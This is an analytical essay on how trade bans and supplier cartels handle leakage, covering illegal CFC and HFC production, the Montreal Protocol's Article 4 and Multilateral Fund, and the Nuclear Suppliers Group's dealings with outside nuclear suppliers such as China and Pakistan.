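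The emissions then fell quickly. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes a year, slightly less than before the increase, and global emissions had also dropped sharply. The decline followed the publicity and a series of Chinese inspections, which suggests that enforcement worked once people knew where to look. But the illegal production had lasted several years while governments' official reports showed nothing unusual, and it might have continued much longer without the air measurements.

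The illegal CFC production in China resembled leakage in that production moved from factories that the authorities supervised to workshops that they did not. But China had accepted the ban, so the production had not moved outside the agreement. A trade ban against non-parties could not have prevented it, because the illegal producers and at least some of their customers were in the same country.

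### Illegal trade in HFCs

Smuggling has since spread to the chemicals that replaced CFCs. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 the parties agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce them in stages. The European Union had already begun limiting sales with quotas. Most developing countries did not have to freeze their consumption until 2024, so for several years European buyers faced a shortage while producers in countries such as China could still expand.

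Estimates of illegal trade are large, though they come from organisations with an interest in the subject. In 2022 European manufacturers suggested that it could account for as much as 30% of the market and cost them up to €640 million a year in profits. The Environmental Investigation Agency calculates that a smuggler can make more than €20,000 on each tonne. The German state of Hessen, a more independent source, surveyed car repair shops in 2019 and concluded that about a quarter of the most common car refrigerant used there was illegal. Of the respondents, 68% did not know whether the gas they bought was covered by a quota, so many buyers may have been breaking the rules unknowingly.

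Governments are finding more of this trade. The tenth Operation Demeter, an international customs campaign, reported 115% more seizures of HFCs and ozone-depleting chemicals than the ninth. The increase could reflect better inspection as well as more smuggling. In March 2025 Romanian authorities prosecuted two companies for not properly paying tax on refrigerant sales, which caused about €2 million in damages. The first person convicted under the US law that limits HFCs had smuggled refrigerants across the border hidden in vehicles and offered them for sale online.

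The smugglers use many of the methods that worked for CFCs, including false labels, concealed cylinders and cargoes supposedly in transit. But customs officers now have a harder job. In 2013 developing countries reported using eight HCFCs, an older group of substitutes, and two of them made up more than 96% of the total. In 2023 they reported 58 HFCs and blends. Online sales also let dealers reach customers in many countries without a shop or regular distributor.

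Whether an illegal shipment adds to world production depends on the rules in the country where it was produced. Before 2024, a Chinese factory could make an extra tonne of HFCs for the European black market without exceeding any national limit under the treaty. If the limits that now apply in China are effective, that tonne must come out of a fixed total, and smuggling mainly changes who uses it. The limits fail if the factory hides its production as well as its exports, as the makers of CFC-11 did. Similar limits also don't yet apply to the developing countries with the latest timetable, which don't have to freeze their HFC consumption until 2028.

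## How the Montreal Protocol's trade bans worked

By the end of 1992, China, India and South Korea had all joined the Montreal Protocol. In 1997, by the OECD's count, 24 countries were still outside it, with about 120 million people in total and no significant CFC industry. The parties had used both a threat and an offer to bring outsiders in. Article 4 of the treaty bans trade in CFCs with non-parties, and a fund agreed in 1990 pays developing countries for the extra costs of complying. It is still hard to say how much each measure achieved.

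### What Article 4 bans

The bans took effect in stages. From 1 January 1990, a year after the treaty came into force, each party had to ban imports of the original five CFCs and three halons from any non-party, according to the current text of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*. This ban closed the most direct route for leakage.

The original treaty required only developing-country parties to stop exporting CFCs to non-parties, starting in 1993. Other parties could continue, but from that year they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption. Suppose a country with a consumption limit of 80,000 tonnes makes 100,000 tonnes and sells 20,000 to a non-party. In 1992 its consumption counts as 80,000 tonnes, which is within its limit. In 1993 the same production and sales count as 100,000 tonnes, so it can keep exporting 20,000 tonnes only by cutting supply at home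 by the same amount. As the OECD explains, the rule gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. The parties then amended the treaty to ban all exports of these chemicals to non-parties from 1 January 1993.

Without another rule, a non-party could still have exported CFCs inside refrigerators. The parties therefore drew up a list of six groups of goods containing CFCs or halons: vehicle air conditioners, refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, aerosols other than medical ones, portable fire extinguishers, insulation boards and pipe covers, and pre-polymers (ingredients for plastics). The list took effect in May 1992. Parties then had a year to ban imports of these goods from non-parties, unless they had formally objected to the list. The parties never made similar lists for the chemicals they added to the treaty in 1990 and 1992. Those chemicals were due to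 be phased out before a ban on goods could start, and the main producers had joined by then.

Parties must also discourage exports to non-parties of technology for making or using CFCs. Equipment for recycling or destroying the chemicals, or for developing substitutes, is exempt, so the treaty does not stop a country outside it from buying what it needs to give up CFCs.

The parties may exempt a non-party from the bans if a meeting of the parties finds that it complies fully with the treaty's controls and has submitted data showing this. A government that stays out for political reasons can therefore keep its trade, but only by accepting roughly the same burdens as a member. The exemption also makes the bans easier to defend under world trade law, because they depend on what a country does rather than whether it has signed.

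A country can be a party for one chemical and a non-party for another. Governments have to ratify each amendment separately, and those that don't are non-parties for trade in the chemicals it adds. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the Protocol, but only 116 had ratified the 1990 amendment and 72 the 1992 amendment. A country that had ratified only the original treaty could buy CFCs from other parties, but it could not buy carbon tetrachloride, which the 1990 amendment covers, from countries that had ratified that amendment.

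### Goods made with CFCs

Article 4 gave the parties until 1 January 1994 to decide whether they could also ban goods made with CFCs but not containing any. Such a ban could have covered a very wide range of products. Electronics firms, for example, washed circuit boards in CFC solvents, and food companies used CFCs for flash freezing.

The treaty's technical panel studied the question in 1993 and advised against a ban. Laboratories could have found traces of CFCs in some products, but only at great expense. Other products, including electronics cleaned with CFC solvents, retained no traces. For these, customs officers would have had to rely on paperwork from countries that had no duty under the treaty to check it. Each item also took very little CFC to make, so the panel concluded that the cost of detection greatly outweighed the benefit to the ozone layer. The parties agreed but asked the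 panel to review the question regularly.

From 1987 to 1993, however, exporters could not know what the parties would decide. An electronics company planning a factory in a non-party had to allow for its largest markets closing.

### When joining starts to pay

Barrett's 1999 article explains how trade bans can change a government's decision. Protecting the ozone layer resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by leaving the cuts to others, although all would be better off if everyone cut. A trade ban makes the decision to join more like a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what the others do. The more countries have joined, the more trade an outsider loses by staying out.

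Suppose there are 30 similar countries. Joining costs each of them 10, and an outsider loses 1 in trade for every member. (The benefit of other countries' cuts doesn't affect the choice, because a country gets it whether or not it joins.) With 4 members, a country would lose 4 by staying out and 10 by joining, so it stays out. With 15 members, it would lose 15 by staying out, so it joins. The tipping point is 10 members, where the two choices cost the same. A group of 8 would tend to lose its members, while a group of 12 would attract the other 18 countries.

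A payment of 4 to each country that joins reduces the cost of joining to 6, and the tipping point falls to 6 members. A group of 8 would then grow instead of shrinking. In principle, the members would not have to pay everyone. If they start with 6, the next country needs a payment of 4 to make joining as good as staying out, the one after that needs 3, then 2, then 1, and the remaining countries need nothing. A total of 10, plus a little extra to make joining strictly better, could bring in all 24 outsiders. But countries would probably hold out for the same payment as the others.

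Real countries differ in size, so the tipping point depends on the members' share of trade rather than their number. For an exporter, losing access to the American market could matter more than losing 50 small ones.

In this model, the first countries to join pay the full cost while the trade ban is still too weak to bring in others. A minimum participation clause can protect them. If an agreement takes effect only after 12 countries have ratified it, the early ones pay nothing until then. Once it is in force, a member that left would save 10 but lose 11 in trade with the rest. If the clause required only 8 ratifications, the agreement could take effect with too few members to deter any from leaving. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed at least 11 ratifications, from parties that accounted for two thirds of estimated world consumption in 1986.

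Some countries may join before membership reaches the tipping point because joining suits them anyway. Sandler and Murdoch (1994), in *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, compared countries' CFC cuts in the late 1980s with what economic theory predicts if each country acts purely in its own interest. National income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the variation in cuts between countries, and also seemed to explain which countries took part in the treaty's first controls. They concluded that the treaty may have been "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation".

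Their result is good evidence against crediting the trade bans with the first cuts. It is much weaker evidence about countries that joined in the 1990s, after the parties had replaced the original 50% cut with a phase-out. It can also be combined with Barrett's argument. If joining cost the United States and a few other large markets little or nothing, they did not need a threat to join. But once they were members, the ban could impose a real loss on countries that sold to them.

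### Whether members would enforce the ban

A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, since their exporters lose customers and their buyers lose suppliers. An outsider might therefore doubt that they would enforce it. Barrett argues that the threat was credible for CFCs mainly because members worried about leakage. Suppose a ban on trade with one outsider costs the members 2. If they would lose business worth 5 to the outsider's firms by leaving trade open, they are better off enforcing the ban. If they would lose only 1 to leakage, enforcing the ban would leave them worse off, and the outsider could reasonably expect them not to do it.

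The threat depends on how much leakage members expect, which may be more than occurs. CFC production outside the treaty turned out to offset only a small part of the members' cuts, but governments could not know that in 1987. American producers were worried about foreign competition. *Strengthening the Global Regulation of Hydrofluorocarbons under the Montreal Protocol* (du Toit, 2024) gives strict rules at home as one reason they called for international controls, which would bind their competitors too.

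However, leakage can support a second kind of threat, which a trade ban weakens. Cirone and Urpelainen (2013), in *Trade sanctions in international environmental policy*, used game theory to compare cooperation with and without sanctions. Suppose a country wants to protect the ozone layer and tells its neighbour that it will cut CFCs only as long as the neighbour does too. Without a trade ban, the country would lose business by cutting alone, so the neighbour has reason to believe the threat. With a ban, the country's firms are safe from the neighbour's competition, and it would probably keep cutting whatever the neighbour did. The neighbour knows this and has less reason to cut. Cirone and Urpelainen therefore find that sanctions can impede cooperation, even though they prevent free riders from gaining an unfair competitive advantage.

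This was probably a small problem for CFCs, because few governments can have expected the rich countries to return to them. The United States had banned CFCs in non-essential aerosols in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway had taken similar steps without waiting for a treaty. A threat to abandon the cuts would have been hard to believe with or without a trade ban. The objection is stronger where the leading countries would abandon their own limits if others did not follow.

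### South Korea

South Korea's electronics exports were worth $13.5 billion in 1989, and the OECD considered that the treaty's trade provisions put the country's access to the main markets, the United States and Europe, at risk. South Korea joined the treaty in 1992.

Its CFC industry was tiny by comparison. American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs in 1987, when American industry used about a third of the world's output. At the prices this implies, all the CFCs that South Korea made in 1992 would have sold for something like $15 million. Even a small chance of losing the electronics trade would have outweighed the benefit of keeping the chemical plants. (The $13.5 billion overstates what was at risk, since it covers all electronics exports, including any that factories made without CFCs or sold to other non-parties.)

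Money does not explain South Korea's decision well. Early estimates of its adaptation costs were much higher than the support it could expect from the fund for developing countries. When it qualified for the developing-country group in 1994, it accepted a request not to draw on the fund, so it went without that support.

However, one weakness in the case for the trade bans is that the rule that most threatened South Korean electronics, a ban on goods made with CFCs, never came into force. The parties abandoned the idea in 1993, the year after South Korea joined. If the threat persuaded South Korea to join, it did so before anyone knew whether the parties could carry it out.

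The ban on exports to non-parties was a more definite threat. It was due to start on 1 January 1993, when South Korea still imported about half of the CFCs it used. Its electronics factories could have lost much of their solvent supply at once, whereas a member could reduce its use in stages. South Korea might eventually have made enough CFCs for itself, but probably not within a few months. The export ban explains the timing of South Korea's decision to join at least as well as the possible ban on electronics does.

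The OECD lists other reasons South Korea and other countries had for joining. The public had become much more worried about the ozone layer, members could get technical help with substitutes, and multinational companies had made clear that they were abandoning CFCs. A government that expected its customers to stop wanting CFC-based products had a reason to move away from CFCs whatever the treaty required. The evidence that trade mattered to South Korea is strong, but no one has shown that the country would have stayed out without the bans.

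### India, China and the Multilateral Fund

The trade bans gave the parties less influence over India and China, which both had huge home markets. The OECD thought countries with large domestic economies could become self-sufficient in CFCs. India already made as much as it used. China imported more than half of its CFCs in 1992, so an export ban would have hurt it at first, but it could have built more plants to replace the imports.

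According to du Toit, Egypt, Mexico and Uganda were the only developing countries to sign at the outset. The trade bans and the ten-year delay for developing countries had not persuaded the others to join. Their governments were reluctant to limit their own growth to solve a problem that richer countries had caused, and India and China made clear that they would join only if they received adequate financial help. The two countries had nearly 40% of the world's people, so the other parties needed them to join.

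The parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund at their London meeting in 1990. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of following the treaty, meaning the extra expense of complying compared with carrying on as before. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a different coolant, the Fund can pay for the conversion but not for the factory itself. Developed countries contribute according to the scale used for the United Nations budget. Seven developed and seven developing countries sit on the committee that approves projects, so neither group can decide alone.

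The initial budget for 1991–1993 was $160 million, with a further $80 million to cover India and China if they joined, as both soon did. The parties then agreed budgets of $510 million for 1994–1996 and $540 million for 1997–1999. By 1997 the World Bank and two UN agencies had projects worth about $520 million, which they expected to cut annual use of ozone-depleting chemicals by roughly 85,000 tonnes. That is a one-time cost of about $6,000 for each tonne of annual use eliminated.

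These sums were small compared with what the chemicals were worth to rich countries. The first budget, including the money for India and China, averaged $80 million a year, split among all the contributors. American companies alone had been selling CFCs worth more than six times that each year, and Americans owned over $128 billion worth of equipment that relied on them.

The OECD concluded that the Fund and the trade bans worked in sequence. The Fund's money was crucial in bringing in India and China. Once they had joined, the market outside the treaty was so small that practically every other country had good reason to join too. In the example's terms, the Fund lowered the tipping point, and two very large members joining pushed the remaining countries past it.

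Barrett is more sceptical about what payments can do alone. He argues that they have almost no effect on how much cooperation an agreement can sustain when it has to rely on threats that its members would find it worthwhile to carry out. The Montreal payments also created another enforcement problem, because the parties had to make rich countries keep paying for cuts in poor ones as well as cut their own emissions.

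Barrett thinks that paying countries' costs of joining made the trade bans fairer. Some countries that stay out of a treaty have little interest in what it protects, and threatening to cut off their trade would make them pay for other people's benefit. If members cover the costs of joining, a country that still refuses has less reason to complain about losing trade.

The OECD reported that the payments also led some countries to rapidly acquire capacity to produce ozone-depleting chemicals so that they could claim more compensation for closing it. China kept building halon plants while applying for money to convert one, du Toit notes, and the Fund's committee responded by restricting payments for closing plants while other production continued. Like leakage, a factory built to attract such a payment adds to output because of the agreement, but its owner has not taken customers from firms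 in member countries.

### Telling the causes apart

The effect of the bans is hard to measure because several changes happened at once. Parties stopped importing CFCs from outsiders in January 1990, agreed to create the Fund that June, and stopped exporting to outsiders in January 1993. China, India and South Korea joined between June 1990 and January 1993, while substitutes were becoming cheaper and more common. The OECD considered the effects impossible to separate.

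A successful trade ban also leaves little evidence that it worked. As Barrett points out, if the threat of a ban is credible and large enough, everyone gives in and nobody has to carry it out. The record would look the same if the threat had made no difference and countries had joined for other reasons.

Even when trade does fall, the cause can be hard to identify. Chinese refrigerator exports dropped by 58% between 1988 and 1991, but Chinese firms that switched to CFC-free technology exported more. This helped persuade China to bring its phase-out of CFCs and halons forward by five years. The ban on goods containing CFCs did not take effect until after 1991, so the drop in exports may have come from importers preparing for the ban or from foreign buyers turning away from CFCs on their own.

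Comparing countries is more useful. South Korea joined with a large export trade at risk and received no money from the Fund. India needed few imported CFCs and held out until money was available. The simplest explanation is that trade mattered more for South Korea and money more for India, with China somewhere in between. This inference is based on three countries and cannot establish what any of them would have done under different terms.

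Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2023), in *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover*, studied how quickly countries ratified the Montreal Protocol's four amendments adopted between 1990 and 1999. Developed countries took an average of 4.4 years to ratify the 1990 amendment, and developing countries took 7.8. They estimated a country's chance of ratifying in a given year from the number of regional trade agreements it belonged to and the number of clauses in those agreements about ozone-depleting chemicals. Such clauses may require members to control the chemicals or to comply with the Protocol itself.

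Each additional trade agreement was associated with a 36–45% higher chance of ratifying the 1990 amendment in a given year, and an ozone clause in the agreement with a further 22–30% increase. A 10% chance would rise to about 14% with one more agreement, and to 17–19% if that agreement contained an ozone clause. The estimated increases for the other three amendments depend heavily on the statistical method, ranging from 5% to 61% for an agreement and from 10% to 180% for a clause.

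Lundberg and colleagues suggest that governments ratified sooner to protect what they gained from freer trade. Their preferred method accounts for lasting differences between countries and for events that affected all countries in the same year. But it does not rule out that a new government might open its economy and ratify environmental treaties at the same time, without one causing the other. Because every country eventually ratified these amendments, the study measures only how soon they did so. It leaves out the original treaty because most countries had joined before the first trade agreements with ozone clauses took effect in 1994. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that trade can speed up ratification, but it cannot show whether Article 4 brought in South Korea or China.

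Their data also cast some doubt on how much formal enforcement matters. Ozone clauses in trade agreements helped hold down CFC and halon use whether or not countries could enforce them through the agreement's dispute procedure. Lundberg and colleagues offer two explanations: most countries were already below their limits, so there was little to enforce, and the Protocol was binding on them anyway.

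### The coming ban on trade in HFCs

The parties will use a trade ban again for HFCs, the greenhouse gases that replaced earlier refrigerants, but after a much longer delay. Under the 2016 amendment, published in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024), the limits on HFCs needed 20 ratifications to take effect in January 2019. The ban on trading HFCs with non-parties needs 70 and cannot start before 1 January 2033. The higher number makes sense in Barrett's model, because a trade ban with only 20 members might lose them a lot of business and put little pressure on other countries.

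The second threshold is no longer an obstacle. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications in November 2025, and a year later 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Five of the 22 that had not are African: Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. Over 92% of the world's people live in countries that had ratified by October, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

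Nearly nine tenths of the parties have therefore ratified more than six years before the ban can begin. So an agreement of this kind can attract very wide membership without a trade ban in force, at least when it builds on a treaty everyone has already joined. The prospect of the ban may still have encouraged ratification, because a government that imports refrigerants knows that its suppliers must stop selling to it in 2033 if it stays out, and may see no point in waiting.

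Money was again part of the deal. China and India had long resisted adding HFCs to the treaty, arguing in part that these gases belonged in climate negotiations. In June 2016 India and the United States said they would work towards an amendment that year, with more funding from donor countries. The Multilateral Fund has since approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries.

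The Fund's next budget may be tight. The treaty's technical panel estimated that the Fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, allAfrica reported in November 2026. A few days later the parties agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left unspent from earlier years. The total is 41–57% of the panel's estimate, though the Ozone Secretariat calls it adequate. Countries that have already ratified are unlikely to leave over the budget, but they may find it harder to meet their limits.

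The late start also means that developed countries will make most of their cuts while parties can still trade HFCs with outsiders. Most developed countries must cut HFCs to 30% of their baseline by 2029, four years before the ban. Because so few people live in countries outside the amendment, leakage to non-parties is probably a smaller risk than production in countries that have joined but have later deadlines.

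The HFC ban will also be narrower than the one for CFCs. Article 4 required the parties to list goods containing CFCs, but it has no such requirement for HFCs. After 2033 it will bar a non-party from selling a cylinder of HFCs to a party, but not an air conditioner filled with the same gas.

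## Nuclear suppliers outside the export guidelines

A government that wants a plant that can make material for nuclear weapons needs only one willing supplier, even if eleven others refuse. By contrast, extra CFC production in China, India and South Korea did the Montreal Protocol little damage, because it offset only a few per cent of other countries' cuts. Several capable nuclear suppliers stayed outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) until the 1990s or later, and some sold to countries that its members had turned away. Within the group, France blocked a rule that most of the founders wanted, and firms in member countries sold equipment that the guidelines did not cover.

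### How a refused buyer finds another seller

*Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) divides the states in the nuclear trade into suppliers, buyers and "thwarters". The thwarters are the great powers, which try to stop sales that could help other countries build nuclear weapons. They worry most about plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which have civilian uses but can also produce material for weapons.

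When suppliers compete for a deal, the buyer can hold out for a lower price, a better product or looser conditions, so a supplier that requires strict inspections is at a disadvantage. The buyer may not have to negotiate with anyone else, as long as the supplier knows that it could. In the early 1950s, for example, France offered India a research reactor, to be studied and built over five years under the authority of the French atomic energy commission. India made sure other suppliers knew about the talks. In 1955 Britain provided the designs for a better reactor and left India with more control over it. Indian officials also used the prospect of Soviet help to get better terms from the United States.

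The great powers can respond by organising the suppliers into a cartel, whose members refuse to sell some items and attach the same conditions to the rest. A refused buyer can then buy only from a supplier outside the cartel. In Gheorghe's theory, a cartel is harder to form when there are more great powers and when their rivalry is more intense, because each has reasons to undermine the others. Gheorghe compares the theory's predictions with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons in three periods.

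| Period | Great powers | Predicted spread | States acquiring weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–74 | Two, in intense rivalry | Steep growth | 7 |
| 1975–90 | Two, in mild rivalry | Slower growth | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | No further growth | 1 (and 1 gave them up) |

For a world with three or more great powers, the theory predicts a moderate rise if their rivalry is mild and a sharp rise if it is intense.

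The counts fit the predictions, but they cover only ten states. If the 1945–74 rate had continued, three or four more states would have acquired weapons by 1990, but at that rate a count of two or fewer would still occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. For 1991–2014 the same rate implies five or six, and a count of one or none would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The clear break therefore comes after 1990, about fifteen years after the group first met. Gheorghe calls the group highly effective from the start, but the timing fits better with *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), which uses British government archives to describe a group that left much of its work unfinished in the 1970s and began to function properly only in the early 1990s. Neither account rules out the possibility that fewer states wanted nuclear weapons after the Cold War.

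South Korea's experience is better evidence that suppliers can stop a buyer if they act together. In the early 1970s it tried to buy a reprocessing plant from France and reactors from Canada. The United States got France to promise to withdraw its offer in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold its reactors, and the United States threatened to stop funding other reactors it had already sold to South Korea. In January 1976 South Korea began to back down. But these governments did not need a group rule to apply this pressure, and South Korea relied on the United States for its defence, so a buyer with less to lose might have kept looking for another supplier.

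### What the outsiders sold

Potter (1988), in *Emerging Nuclear Suppliers*, named twelve countries that specialists often listed as new exporters. Seven of them (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa) had neither accepted the main export rules nor joined the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

China worried specialists most. It began exporting nuclear materials in 1981, mainly to earn foreign currency, according to the CIA's declassified memorandum *China* (1985). Hu (1994), in *China's Nuclear Export Controls*, explains that military orders were falling and the weapons programme had surplus enriched uranium and heavy water. (A heavy-water reactor can run on natural uranium, so its owner can avoid importing enriched fuel and accepting the inspections that come with it.) China would therefore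 probably have looked for customers whatever the NSG did, but some of its customers were looking for a seller because NSG members had refused them.

Brazil is the best-documented case. In 1975 West Germany agreed to supply it with reactors and with enrichment and reprocessing technology, but the United States then pressed West Germany to transfer less. In December 1982 the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission went to China to buy enriched uranium. Wilson Center's *Brazilian Nuclear Cooperation with the People's Republic of China* includes a 1984 memo in which the foreign minister cited as an advantage that Brazil would not have to accept full-scope safeguards, because China was outside the NPT. Several officials said in interviews that Brazil turned to China largely because of the restrictions elsewhere. This is leakage in the strict sense, since the members' refusal caused the outsider's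 sale.

Its size is unknown. One former adviser said that Brazil sent its own uranium to China for enrichment, apparently in 1984 or early 1985. By several accounts, the uranium returned in a container that was supposed to hold porcelain. The people interviewed disagreed about how highly China had enriched it. In October 1985, after an American senator accused China of spreading nuclear technology to Brazil and other countries, the Chinese and Brazilian governments both denied it.

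Argentina also bought uranium and heavy water from China. According to a former Argentine official, it did so around 1982–83. Sources conflict on whether China required safeguards. *Dateline New Delhi*, a 1986 *Foreign Policy* article by the law professor Gary Milhollin, cites press and congressional reports that China supplied heavy water without safeguards from 1980 to 1982 and again in 1985, but Potter wrote that China appeared to have required safeguards on everything it sold to Argentina.

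China's nuclear export practice most likely changed between 1984 and 1985. The CIA recorded Chinese deliveries without safeguards in 1984 to buyers that the published memorandum does not name. China apparently made these deliveries under contracts it had signed before joining the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that January. The CIA knew of no such deliveries in 1985, and in April of that year China and Argentina agreed to ask for safeguards on the nuclear materials and equipment they traded. But the CIA described its information as fragmentary and often contradictory, so it could have missed a shipment.

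The largest alleged sale is among the least certain. Milhollin compared the heavy water that India's reactors needed with its domestic production and declared imports. He calculated that in 1983 India was 68 tonnes short of heavy water it could legally use without inspections. By 1985, when two more reactors had started, the gap had grown to 293 tonnes. He put the largest plausible error at about 60 tonnes. India could have covered the first gap by draining a reactor that was out of service, but not the second. Milhollin concluded that India had either illegally diverted heavy water from inspected supplies or secretly imported it, probably from China, the only country that could legally have sold so much without safeguards. India and China denied the sale, but neither published any figures.

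This argument works only if it rules out every other source, and Milhollin did not consider smuggling from countries inside the group. Hibbs (2017), in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group*, describes a West German exporter who sent Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan with false declarations about the final customer. Officials in Ukraine were also shipping it abroad in lots just under the one-tonne threshold for controls. Hibbs gives no totals, so these shipments might explain much of India's gap or very little. Potter also saw some problems with Milhollin's argument, but had heard a story in Delhi that supported it. In 1980, while India was arguing with the Soviet Union about safeguards on its next supply, China reportedly displayed a large porcelain urn, said to contain a tonne of heavy water, at an industrial exhibition in the city.

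From 1983 Argentina also supplied two research reactors to Peru, agreed to sell a 500-kilowatt one to Algeria, and signed an agreement with Chile for a plant to make research reactor fuel. Brazil, India and South Africa were on Potter's list because they could export, but in the documented deals of the 1980s they were mostly buyers. South Africa, for example, reportedly bought enriched uranium from China.

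The most serious sales came from Pakistan, where North Korea and Iran both obtained enrichment technology. North Korea went on to build nuclear weapons. Pakistani officials blamed a private network run by the scientist A. Q. Khan, though Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this because the government itself had shown interest in exporting the technology. Gheorghe sees the two cases as a sign of the NSG's strength, since both buyers had to go outside it, but they also show that a single outside seller can be enough to spread the technology.

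Potter concluded in 1988 that China and Argentina appeared to have "acted responsibly" in several deals, contrary to what many specialists had expected. This judgement covers only those two countries and those deals, and Potter was building a database of nuclear trade because so little was known about it. Some deals were still secret, including China's 1983 agreement to supply Algeria with a research reactor, which became public only in 1991.

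The outsiders' record also looks better next to that of some members. According to Potter, West Germany, France, Belgium, Italy and Switzerland had all at times been reluctant to lose sales by insisting on strict safeguards, and German companies got around their country's export laws rather openly.

### France and full-scope safeguards

Under the NSG's guidelines of the 1970s, a buyer had to accept inspections of what it bought, but it could keep inspectors out of its other nuclear plants. Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States wanted to make inspections of all a buyer's nuclear plants, known as full-scope safeguards, a condition of sale. In September 1975 British officials believed that four of the seven founding members supported the idea and that two more would accept it if France did.

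France refused to accept a full-scope rule. It had stayed out of the NPT, which it considered discriminatory, and it did not want to tie its exports to the treaty or see the group become a formal institution. The two undecided governments had a good commercial reason to wait for France, because a buyer they turned away could have gone there instead. British officials considered a substitute, under which any plant that handled inspected material would also have to accept inspections. But the members published their guidelines in February 1978 without a full-scope rule.

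The full group of suppliers met on 20–21 September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. West Germany, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union had wanted to continue. France feared that more meetings would anger developing countries, many of which already saw the group as a cartel. The United States, under President Carter, cared more about stopping the spread of reprocessing and had started a separate international study of nuclear fuel. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of the policy, later told Stewart that this had kicked the question of full-scope safeguards "into the long grass".

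During the Cold War, the United States had more trouble over nuclear export rules with its own allies, which competed with it for contracts, than with the Soviet Union. Potter reports that when an American or Soviet delegate could not attend a meeting, he would sometimes give his proxy to the other superpower.

The guidelines continued to influence members' export policies in the 1980s, when the group was not meeting, and members consulted each other in pairs, according to *Reforming Nuclear Export Controls* (Anthony, Ahlström and Fedchenko, 2007). France also gave up the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan after pressure from the United States. But members still undercut each other. In 1978 a French firm sold Romania shielded chambers for handling spent fuel, offering a much better price and less intrusive inspections than its American rival.

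### Equipment that the guidelines did not cover

After losing the French plant, Pakistan turned to enrichment. It mainly bought components with ordinary industrial uses, while the NSG's list covered only items made specially for nuclear purposes. A firm in a member country could therefore supply Pakistan without breaking the guidelines. No business had moved outside the group. The original Montreal Protocol left a similar gap by not covering refrigerators filled with CFCs.

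Stewart follows the trade in inverters, electrical devices that are also used in lifts. The British government knew in 1976 that Pakistan might be trying to buy them for enrichment, but did not decide to control their export until 1978. Even then, a trade official doubted the control would work and worried about its effect on ordinary business. Pakistan could look for another supplier, so Britain also had to persuade other governments to control exports. It approached five countries it believed made suitable inverters and six more that might. It did not approach the Soviet Union, China, India, South Korea, Brazil or several others it thought capable of making them.

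Stewart thinks the Nuclear Suppliers Group would probably have become a key forum for controlling dual-use goods if it had kept meeting. That is plausible for the 1980s as a whole, when only some members controlled them, but less so for Pakistan's early purchases, because regular meetings would not have removed Britain's reasons for avoiding the group on that issue. Britain feared that the Soviet Union would exploit the issue to draw Pakistan closer, and it knew that France preferred informal contacts.

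In 1981 Britain tried another forum, the Zangger Committee, in which exporting countries agree how to interpret the NPT's rule on nuclear sales. Britain proposed controls on enrichment components, but the committee could deal only with items specially designed or prepared for nuclear use, so it adopted only limited measures.

### How the gaps narrowed

In 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors uncovered a secret nuclear weapons programme in Iraq that had relied on foreign suppliers. The NSG's members had already arranged to meet in The Hague that March, and support for their work grew considerably after the discovery. A working group met four times over nine months and drew up controls on dual-use goods. The members adopted a list of 65 items in Warsaw in April 1992, along with the full-scope rule that France had long blocked.

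France had changed its position, announcing in 1991 that it would join the NPT and doing so in August 1992. Stewart argues that France's old policy made less sense after the Cold War and would have damaged its credibility on disarmament. The new rule also changed little for the other members. The United States and Germany had already adopted it on their own, and with France in the NPT it would not affect trade within the group. However, the members could not fully agree on sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants. Gheorghe writes that they banned these sales, but Stewart finds that the formal policy never went beyond "exercising restraint" and that the members went on discussing it for most of the next two decades. In practice they have sold few such plants since 1991, and only to countries that already had the technology.

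The Nuclear Suppliers Group had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's Article 4, which bans trade with non-parties, so its members could still trade with countries that had not joined. Instead, they set conditions for buyers, an approach that some proposed agreements on AI chips follow. A country that the NPT does not recognise as a nuclear-armed state could now buy a reactor from a member only if it let inspectors into all its nuclear plants. Most suppliers outside the group were also importers, so the rule affected them even though they had not accepted it.

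It is hard to say how much the rule contributed to the changes that followed. Argentina, South Africa and Brazil had all joined the group by 1996, which fits the idea that they wanted access to the members' technology. But some of the change had begun earlier. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and by one account the Brazilian government of 1990–92 had already ended the secret cooperation with China. The 1992 rule may have made it more attractive to finish a process that domestic politics had started.

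The influence of access to technology is easier to trace in China's case. China wanted to build nuclear power stations and needed foreign designs and equipment. In 1983 it announced that it would join the IAEA. According to the CIA, it did so partly to limit criticism of its exports and partly to improve its chances of getting American nuclear technology. Membership did not oblige it to require safeguards on all its exports, but its October 1984 agreement with Brazil required them unconditionally. In July 1985 it accepted inspections of its imports from Japan and signed a nuclear agreement with the United States. Exports without safeguards earned China foreign currency but put at risk its access to the technology it wanted to buy with that money.

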